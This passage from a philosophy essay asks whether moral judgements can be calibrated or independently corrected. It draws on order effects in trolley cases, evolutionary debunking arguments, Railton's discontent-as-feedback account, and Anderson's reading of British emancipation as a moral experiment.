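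Suppose a hundred people judge the diversion first and another hundred judge the footbridge first. If 70 of the first group approve of the diversion but only 50 of the second do, the order has probably influenced some of them, whatever the right answer is. The difference could be justified if the footbridge made the second group notice something important, but not if it remains in the final answers people give after considering both cases, because both groups then have the same information.

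In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers, who know the cases well and have practice in setting aside irrelevant details, are less prone to such effects. According to the current Stanford entry, they found that philosophers were vulnerable to both order and framing effects, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced them. This counts directly against the hope that Rawls's conditions for considered judgements are enough to remove distortion, because a philosopher can be calm, informed and disinterested and still be influenced by which case she read first.

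Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium can take such findings into account, because psychology is one of its background theories. Survey researchers can easily balance the order effect by presenting the cases in each order to half of the participants, but an individual philosopher can't forget the case she read first. She may know that people who start with the footbridge case are less willing to approve of the diversion, but not whether they are too reluctant or the others too willing. Nor is there any reason to think that the truth lies halfway between.

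An order effect in one pair of cases is weak evidence about moral judgement in general. Many people hesitate over the trolley problem, so a slight influence can change their answer. It would be surprising if the order of presentation changed many people's minds about whether it is wrong to set fire to a cat. The evidence casts most doubt on judgements about difficult cases, which are the ones for which philosophers most need a reliable instrument.

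### What do the trolley cases measure?

Other experiments examine what moral judgements respond to. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2001 that "personal" cases such as the footbridge activated brain areas associated with emotion more than "impersonal" cases such as the diversion did. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that people react against pushing because our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a very long time, while killing by diverting a trolley has been possible only for the past century or two. He thinks it does not matter morally how long a way of killing has existed, and concludes that moral theorists should not give such reactions a central role.

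The brain scans do not establish this, because an emotional response can be accurate, as fear of a snake often is. Singer must also assume that there is no morally important difference between pushing a man and diverting a trolley towards him, which is itself a moral judgement. Someone who thinks it matters whether a victim's body is used as a means will reject that assumption.

Irikefe describes a 2015 study in which Guy Kahane and colleagues asked participants about four dilemmas, including the footbridge, where sacrificing one person would save more people. Philosophers usually call the decision to sacrifice the one person "utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone. Participants also rated how acceptable they found six kinds of business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive adding about $3,000 a year to his expenses,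 and completed scales for psychopathic traits and empathic concern.

People who favoured the sacrifice tended to be more lenient about the misconduct. Leniency correlated at 0.25 with choosing the sacrifice and at 0.31 with rating it as less wrong. It also correlated at 0.58 with psychopathic traits and at 0.29 with lower empathic concern. Kahane and colleagues set out to challenge the assumption that the "utilitarian" answers express an impartial concern for the greater good. If they are right, researchers who used these dilemmas to measure that concern were partly measuring something else, possibly a general willingness to overlook wrongdoing.

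Irikefe uses the correlations to argue that judgements about philosophers' cases are connected with everyday morality. The connection is weak, since correlations of 0.25 and 0.31 mean that the measures share only about 6 and 10 percent of their variance. Both measures were also questionnaires. Participants rated a description of an executive who padded his expenses, but nobody checked how they behaved themselves.

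The study also suggests how a partial calibration might work. A person who sees little wrong with fraud has misjudged an easy case, which is some reason to give less weight to her view of a hard one. But plenty of people who condemn fraud also favour the sacrifice, and the correlation gives no reason to discount their views.

### When there may be nothing to measure

The calibration challenge assumes that moral judgements are meant to report something that exists independently of them, which many philosophers doubt. Harman thinks his argument gives some support to nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts. In its extreme version, morality is an illusion, so there would be nothing to calibrate moral judgements against. In the more moderate version Harman describes, moral judgements express feelings or are something like commands. Asking how accurately they record moral facts would then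 be confused, just as it would be to ask how accurate the exclamation "Alas!" is.

Even so, someone with the moderate view can ask whether a judgement reflects what a person cares about when she has thought it through. A man who calls his colleague's mistake unforgivable may have forgiven it by the next morning. His outburst misrepresented his settled attitude, which he and others can learn about by other means. Similarly, Rawls sometimes described his method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. He compared it to working out the grammar behind a speaker's sense of which sentences sound right. Daniels points out a limit to that comparison. Once linguists have identified a speaker's grammar, they don't ask whether she ought to have a different one, but people do ask that about someone's morality.

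Constructivists hold that a moral judgement is correct if it agrees with the result of a suitable procedure. In Rawls's theory, the principles of justice are those that people would choose in a fair situation, without knowing their own place in society or their particular preferences. A wealthy man who judges that inheritance tax is unjust can therefore be wrong even if there are no moral facts beyond the procedure, because he might have chosen differently if he had not known he was wealthy.

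This target is not fully independent of the instrument. Rawls allows people to change the procedure if it yields principles that clash with their considered judgements, until the two agree. The philosopher R. M. Hare complained that a procedure rigged to match intuitions can't justify them. Rawls would answer that the procedure must also fit other beliefs, for example about what makes a choice fair. Whether this is enough depends on how independent those beliefs are of the judgements they are supposed to test, which is why Daniels wanted background theories to have separate support.

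The political theorists Ronzoni and Valentini treat intuitions as "potential reflections of an independent moral reality", preferring not to decide in advance whether that reality exists. This is sensible for someone who wants to get on with moral inquiry, but an inquirer who doesn't know whether it exists can't say what it would mean for her judgements to be systematically wrong.

Order effects matter on all these views except extreme nihilism. Regnault had to assume that air has only one temperature at a time, whereas Rawls accepts that even one person might reach different reflective equilibria, depending on the judgements she starts with and the course her reflection takes. For a realist, who believes in independent moral facts, at most one of two conflicting equilibria is correct. For a constructivist who identifies the right principles with the outcome of reflection, there may be no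 single right answer.

Constructivists can perform a type of calibration by comparing people's quick judgements with those the same people make when well informed, calm and impartial, then using the difference to correct other quick judgements. This requires agreement on which conditions produce better judgements. Someone who believes that anger helps people notice injustices that calm people overlook would reject Rawls's condition of calm. Collecting more judgements from calm and angry people would not settle whether she is right, because she and Rawls disagree about whose judgements to use as the standard.

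## Test whether moral views receive independent correction

Asking more people whether anger distorts moral judgement would only add to the opinions in dispute. Philosophers have therefore looked for a source of correction other than moral opinion. The main candidates are agreement among people who reasoned separately, the discontent that unjust arrangements cause, and trials of different ways of living.

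A moral view can contain several kinds of mistake. A Jamaican planter who defends slavery in 1820 may be wrong about the facts, for example if he believes that slaves are happier than free workers. He may be inconsistent, if he says that everyone has a right to what they earn but makes an exception for the people he owns. He may be partial and give his own income far more weight than their suffering. Or he may hold, as an ultimate value, that the suffering of slaves does not matter. Evidence about how slaves live could correct his factual belief, but it would give him no reason to change the ultimate value.

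### When agreement would be a cross-check

Suppose ten moral traditions condemn the same practice. Assume for simplicity that each would certainly condemn it if it were wrong, and would have an even chance of condemning it if it were permissible. If the traditions formed their views independently, the chance that all ten would condemn a permissible practice is 1 in 1,024. If all ten took their view from two older traditions, the chance is 1 in 4. Agreement can therefore be very strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how independently the traditions formed their views, just as nine AI judges provided only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

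The traditions must also agree on something definite. Defenders and opponents of American slavery, for example, both accepted the Golden Rule but disagreed about what it required.

It is hard to say how often people who reason alone would agree. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people reasoning this way. Each simulated person starts with a rule and considers one case at a time. When the rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or change how closely a case has to fit it. The model guarantees that everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium, but people tended to reach different ones. Some diverged even when they had the same intuitions, starting rules and ways of handling conflicts. Two people can reach different equilibria because, early on, one kept a rule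 where the other kept an intuition.

If the model is roughly right, agreement among people who had reasoned separately would be surprising and therefore good evidence. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that real communities probably reach agreement partly through interaction between their members, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The model may also leave out too much, since it covers only rules and cases, whereas Rawls and Daniels wanted people to consider background theories as well.

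The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between moral codes mostly reflect different ways of life. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. A moral realist can reply that many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts. Two people who argue about boiling lobsters alive may differ only on whether lobsters feel pain. Disagreements that persisted after people agreed on all the relevant facts would be much better evidence for Mackie's view, but such agreement is rare.

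Comparing traditions is most useful against partiality and local prejudice. Each tradition tends to favour its own members, so these biases differ and an outsider can often see them. Comparison would not reveal a bias that all the traditions share. For example, most surviving moral texts from the ancient world are by men, so their agreement about the proper role of women provides little independent confirmation.

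### A shared origin for shared judgements

Evolution could have given every human tradition the same bias. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that people almost everywhere think they have reason to avoid what endangers their lives, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Natural selection easily explains this, since creatures that treated danger as a reason to approach would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

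In Street's account, natural selection acted mainly on simple inherited tendencies, which then influenced people's considered judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's young was called for, and human morality would presumably be very different. Street grants that the evolutionary details are speculative, but the argument depends only on the broad outline.

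Her dilemma for realists concerns how this evolutionary influence relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, forming moral views under the influence of evolution is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Anyone who arrived would have been extremely lucky, so most moral judgements would probably be wrong.

A realist could instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street answers that this is a scientific hypothesis with a better rival, which is that moral judgements were useful because they connected situations with helpful responses. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface is useful for the same reason. The judgement that one should repay kindness is useful in this way whether or not it is true. The rival hypothesis is simpler because it does not need independent moral truths.

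Realists may hope that careful reflection has removed evolution's influence, as a sailor with a compass can correct for the wind. Street replies that people can assess a moral judgement only by relying on other moral judgements. If evolution distorted the whole set, the judgements they rely on are as distorted as the ones they assess.

The philosopher David Enoch offered a realist reply in 2010 that assumes survival is at least somewhat good. If so, people's judgements would tend to be right because natural selection led them to value what helps them survive, even though selection never detected goodness. Similarly, low air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows, although neither causes the other.

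Enoch's reply shows that a match between evolution and moral truth need not be a coincidence. But he has to assume a moral truth, that survival is good, to show that moral judgements are reliable. Realists can fairly say that nobody can defend eyesight without relying on eyesight either. But an intelligent species descended from social insects could use the same argument, assuming that the survival of the hive is good and concluding that evolution had made its moral judgements reliable, including the judgement that individual lives hardly matter. If there are independent moral truths, they and we cannot both be right about the value of individual lives, and Enoch's argument gives neither species a way to find out who is mistaken.

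Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On that view, evolution helped create both moral judgements and the standard for them, so the insects and humans might each be right about what their own kind has reason to do.

### Does moral history converge?

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history provides evidence for moral realism that evolution cannot explain away. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and judicial torture and given women the vote. Huemer calls this trend liberal, meaning it favours equality, respect for individuals, and less violence and coercion. Genes change too slowly to explain the trend, and many of the changes oppose the favouritism towards one's own group that natural selection would encourage. In his view, the best explanation is that liberal values are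 objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this.

The trend counts against any theory on which biology fixes moral opinion, but many causes other than genes could explain it. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to their truth, so a realist needs separate evidence that they converged for the right reasons. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical record fits antirealism better than Huemer's theory.

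In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that societies change their values in predictable ways as they get richer. He also doubts that values have converged at all, since opinions might vary as much today as they did thousands of years ago. If every society became more liberal by the same amount, they would still disagree as much as before.

A realist could accept that wealth caused the change but argue that it improved people's judgement, because hunger and fear make people less fair. Wealth would then work like the shade around a thermometer. But a critic could say that comfort has made people forget duties of loyalty and sacrifice. We can't decide between these explanations without first knowing which set of values is better.

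The spread of abolition also shows that counting societies can mislead. According to 80,000 Hours, whose podcast interviewed the historian Christopher Brown, people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but only the British movement that began in the 1700s became a lasting and successful campaign against it. The Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people won their own freedom, makes that claim debatable. Still, most countries that later banned slavery did not decide to do so in isolation. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that the British Navy spent decades suppressing the slave trade. Today's nearly universal condemnation of slavery is therefore closer to a few readings that many countries adopted, some of them under pressure, than to nearly two hundred independent ones. The number of countries adds little to the case for condemning slavery, though this is no reason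 to doubt the condemnation.

### Discontent as feedback

The American philosopher Peter Railton described a different source of correction in his paper "Moral Realism" (1986). In his first example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him feel worse, and that clear fluids would help. If he happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he may start to want them without ever learning why they work. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what he would want for himself in his situation if he were fully informed, and that experience can bring his actual wants closer to this.

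Railton then extends the idea to societies. Roughly, an arrangement is morally right if people with full information would approve of it while giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. An arrangement that neglects some people's interests tends to make them discontented. They may strike, flee or rebel, and the people in charge may decide that they would lose less by making concessions. If they make them, the arrangement will take more account of the neglected interests, even if nobody involved has a correct moral theory.

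Of these proposals, this one comes closest to reality "hitting back". A mine owner may sincerely believe that his miners are content, but a strike will show that he is wrong, whatever his moral opinions are. Railton expects norms to come closest to impartiality where nearly everyone benefits from them, as with rules against theft and violence within a group. He expects them to lag where one class gains a lot at another's expense, and a good deal of history fits both expectations.

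The trouble is that the pressure for change depends on people's power as well as on how unjustly others treat them. Suppose that 1,000 dockers each lose £100 a year under an unfair rule, and that 5,000 farm labourers each lose £400 under another. The dockers can stop the port, so half of their grievance turns into pressure. The labourers' employer can evict anyone who complains, so only 1 percent of theirs does. The pressure is

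1,000 × 100 × 0.5 = 50,000 from the dockers,

5,000 × 400 × 0.01 = 20,000 from the labourers.

The labourers' total loss is twenty times as large, but they exert less than half as much pressure. This error is systematic, so waiting for more feedback would not remove it.

People who lose an unjust advantage also press for change. When the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, it gave slaveholders 20 million pounds in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. And some injustices cause little resistance because the victims expect nothing better or, like animals and people not yet born, cannot protest. Slavery lasted for thousands of years despite repeated revolts.

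Railton accepts that discontent can lead to repression instead of reform, and claims only a tendency toward reform. That tendency is enough to correct some false beliefs about what people will put up with, and it can make institutions less partial, but it does not correct ultimate values. Discontent is a sign of injustice only if the interests of the discontented count, an assumption Railton builds into his account of what is right. A king who thinks peasants' interests count for nothing could take a revolt as evidence that he needs a larger army.

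### Correcting a view and punishing the person who holds it

The king might also lose his throne without changing his mind. Suffering for a mistake is different from learning from it, which is easy to overlook when both happen at once, as they do for an engineer whose bridge collapses. In 1837 a pro-slavery mob in Illinois killed Elijah Lovejoy, a newspaper editor who campaigned for abolition. His death was a penalty for his opinion, but it was no evidence that the opinion was wrong. A penalty helps to correct a view only if it depends in some way on the view being mistaken and gives someone a reason to revise it.

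People who act on false beliefs about bridges or medicines often suffer the consequences themselves, or are at least held responsible for them. Moral mistakes usually harm someone else. A planter who was wrong about slavery could profit from his mistake all his life, while it injured his slaves, who already knew that slavery was bad for them.

Penalties can also change behaviour without changing opinions. A planter who freed his slaves because the law required it might still have thought he was entitled to own them. The slave trader John Newton is a better example of a corrected view. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he worked in it. He came to look back on it with horror later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

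The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks pressure can help people reconsider. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that powerful people can easily ignore criticism while their lives go on as usual, so those below them have to disrupt those lives with strikes, boycotts and protests. She gives the example of white Southerners who were happy to discuss segregation for ever as long as nothing changed. This is plausible, but disruption can only make someone pay attention to a reason. It doesn't show that the reason is good, since Lovejoy's killers were disruptive too.

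### From Mill's youth to social experiments

People can also test a moral view by living according to it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try such "experiments of living" so that everyone can see which ways of life are worthwhile.

In a 1991 article, Anderson treats Mill's youth as an experiment of this kind. Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. He fell into a depression that he could not explain or relieve with what he had learned from Bentham. Poetry helped him recover, and he came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. Experience had contradicted his idea of a good life in a way he did not expect or want, and it could do so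 because he already agreed that despair was bad.

Anderson applies the method to the rules of a whole society, following the American philosopher John Dewey. She thinks moral principles are right if everyone could accept them together, and that philosophers cannot find out just by thinking what other people can accept. She calls the use of imaginary cases "simulated deliberation". People often regret real decisions they considered carefully, so she sees little reason to trust decisions that nobody has to live with.

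One of Anderson's examples is the eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued that women should have equal rights immediately because society was violating their rights. He acknowledged that slavery violated slaves' rights too, but proposed to free them so slowly that most would remain slaves for decades, because he was worried about the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes. Anderson sees this as bias, and compares methods that counteract the biases of the powerful with the blinding that protects medical trials from wishful thinking. She says that such methods justify more confidence in conclusions, but not that they guarantee true ones.

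Slaveholders in the American South claimed that their slaves were better off than workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. This is strong evidence against the claim, and it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of justice. A defender of slavery could still explain it away. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a mental illness. As Duhem's argument allows, he kept the claim by rejecting an auxiliary assumption, that people who flee slavery know what is good for them.

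### What British emancipation tested

British abolition is Anderson's main example of a moral experiment, and some politicians at the time saw it that way too. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotts of slave-grown sugar, and enslaved people in the colonies resisted. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, called emancipation a "mighty experiment", according to the historian Dexter Gabriel. Emancipation began on 1 August 1834 and covered about 800,000 people, but most had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

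Gabriel (2023) explains in *The Benefits of Free Labor* that members of Parliament doubted whether slaves would work once freed. English abolitionists therefore argued that free labour would benefit the empire commercially. Both sides had made predictions that events could contradict.

The abolitionists' economic prediction did badly. According to *History in Focus*, the supply of permanent plantation labour fell so far that planters looked for workers in India and China, and only a few planters had expected such a large drop. The freed people were disappointed too, because their living and working conditions stagnated. *Liberty and Slavery*, an American pro-slavery book, treats the outcome as proof that the planters had been right to predict idleness and vagrancy. It also complains that abolitionists ignored the planters' forecast because they thought owning slaves had damaged the planters'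 moral sense. The complaint has some merit, since people can be badly wrong about the morality of slavery and still correctly predict how ending it will affect sugar production.

But plantation labour can fall without people becoming idle. Suppose each member of a family of four worked 60 hours a week in the cane fields, or 240 hours in total. After emancipation, one parent works there for 40 hours a week, and the family spends another 100 hours farming its own plot. The planter's records show that five-sixths of the labour has disappeared. The family still works 140 hours, has 100 more hours for rest or school, and keeps what it grows. Both accounts are accurate, and to judge whether emancipation has succeeded for this family, one has to decide how much sugar matters compared with the family's control over its own time.

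| Observation | Belief it can correct | Value judgement needed to assess slavery or emancipation |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations lost much of their labour | That wages would keep the plantations supplied with workers | How much sugar production matters compared with freedom to leave |
| Slaves fled and free workers did not seek slavery | That slaves were better off | Whether slaves' own preferences count |
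| Freed people contested the terms of their work | That they did not understand or want independence | How much independence people are entitled to |

Most abolitionists did not treat the results of emancipation as a test of whether slavery was wrong. If emancipation had bankrupted every plantation, they would have regretted their forecast but would not have concluded that people may own one another. A boom in sugar after emancipation would not have convinced a committed slaveholder that he had wronged anyone, either.

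The experiment did change what people thought freedom involved. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work, and so won more freedom than many white abolitionists' abstract arguments would have given them. In the process they partly corrected racist beliefs about black people. An abolitionist who valued freedom might have thought that wages were enough, and then learned from the freed people that a labourer whose employer also controls his house is not very free. This is similar to repairing a specification error, because the abolitionist corrects not just a factual forecast but a criterion that left out part of what he cared about. He could discover the omission only because he already cared about the freed people's freedom.

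In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, Fuerstein similarly argues that Dewey's approach treats moral progress as solving problems but also relies on core liberal principles. Without some principles of this kind, an inquirer could not say whether the problem to solve was the planter's shortage of labour or the worker's lack of land.

Historians also disagree about how much of abolition was moral learning. The Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* summarises a dispute in which one side attributes the movement to capitalists' interest in free labour. Thomas Haskell replied that class interest could not explain how abolitionism began or why it became effective. He thought taking part in markets gave people new ways to imagine and respond to the suffering of slaves. If Haskell is right, the change involved something like learning, since people saw that they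 could do something about suffering they had previously accepted. If class interest was the main cause, slavery was still wrong, but its abolition is weaker evidence that societies correct moral mistakes because they are mistakes.

### Boyd's parallel with science

The American philosopher Richard Boyd thought that moral inquiry corrects itself much as science does. In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), he argues that scientists can safely rely on theories in their experiments because those theories are already approximately true. This produces a loop like Chang's epistemic iteration, although Chang is more cautious about calling the results true.

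For Boyd, moral goodness consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, together with the conditions that help these goods support one another. People who start with roughly correct beliefs about their needs can try out social arrangements and use the results to revise those beliefs. Political and technological changes serve as experiments. For example, people could hardly have known how much they needed art or education before some of them had the time and means to pursue them. Boyd can treat emancipation as a source of moral knowledge because it revealed something about what freed people needed.

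His theory also makes Sturgeon's reply to Harman more definite by specifying that cruelty is wrong because it frustrates human needs.

But the loop works only if people start close enough to the truth. Physicists have some evidence that they did, because their theories lead to successful predictions and their independent measurements agree. In Boyd's theory, the corresponding success is that people meet their needs better. Experience can correct beliefs about what meets those needs, and it can expose inconsistency or partiality in someone who already accepts that everyone's needs count. But it does not test the assumption that meeting human needs is what makes something right, so that assumption stays in place through every round, like the 2-degree error that affected both the vessel and the mixture.

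Street argues that naturalists, who identify moral facts with natural ones, also face her dilemma if they are genuine realists. If human needs are what matters regardless of what people value, naturalists must still explain evolution's influence on people's values. They can avoid the dilemma by saying that human needs matter because of people's attitudes, but then those attitudes help set the standard.

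The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another problem in the early 1990s. They imagined two planets where people use the word "right" and keep improving their moral views. On one planet, experience pushes those views towards whatever produces the most welfare, and on the other, towards respecting certain duties whatever the consequences. On Boyd's account, "right" refers to whatever guides its use, so it means something different on each planet. Yet if visitors from the two planets argued about whether a doctor may kill one patient to save five, they would seem to disagree about the same question. More experience would make each visitor better at applying their own planet's standard without resolving the disagreement.
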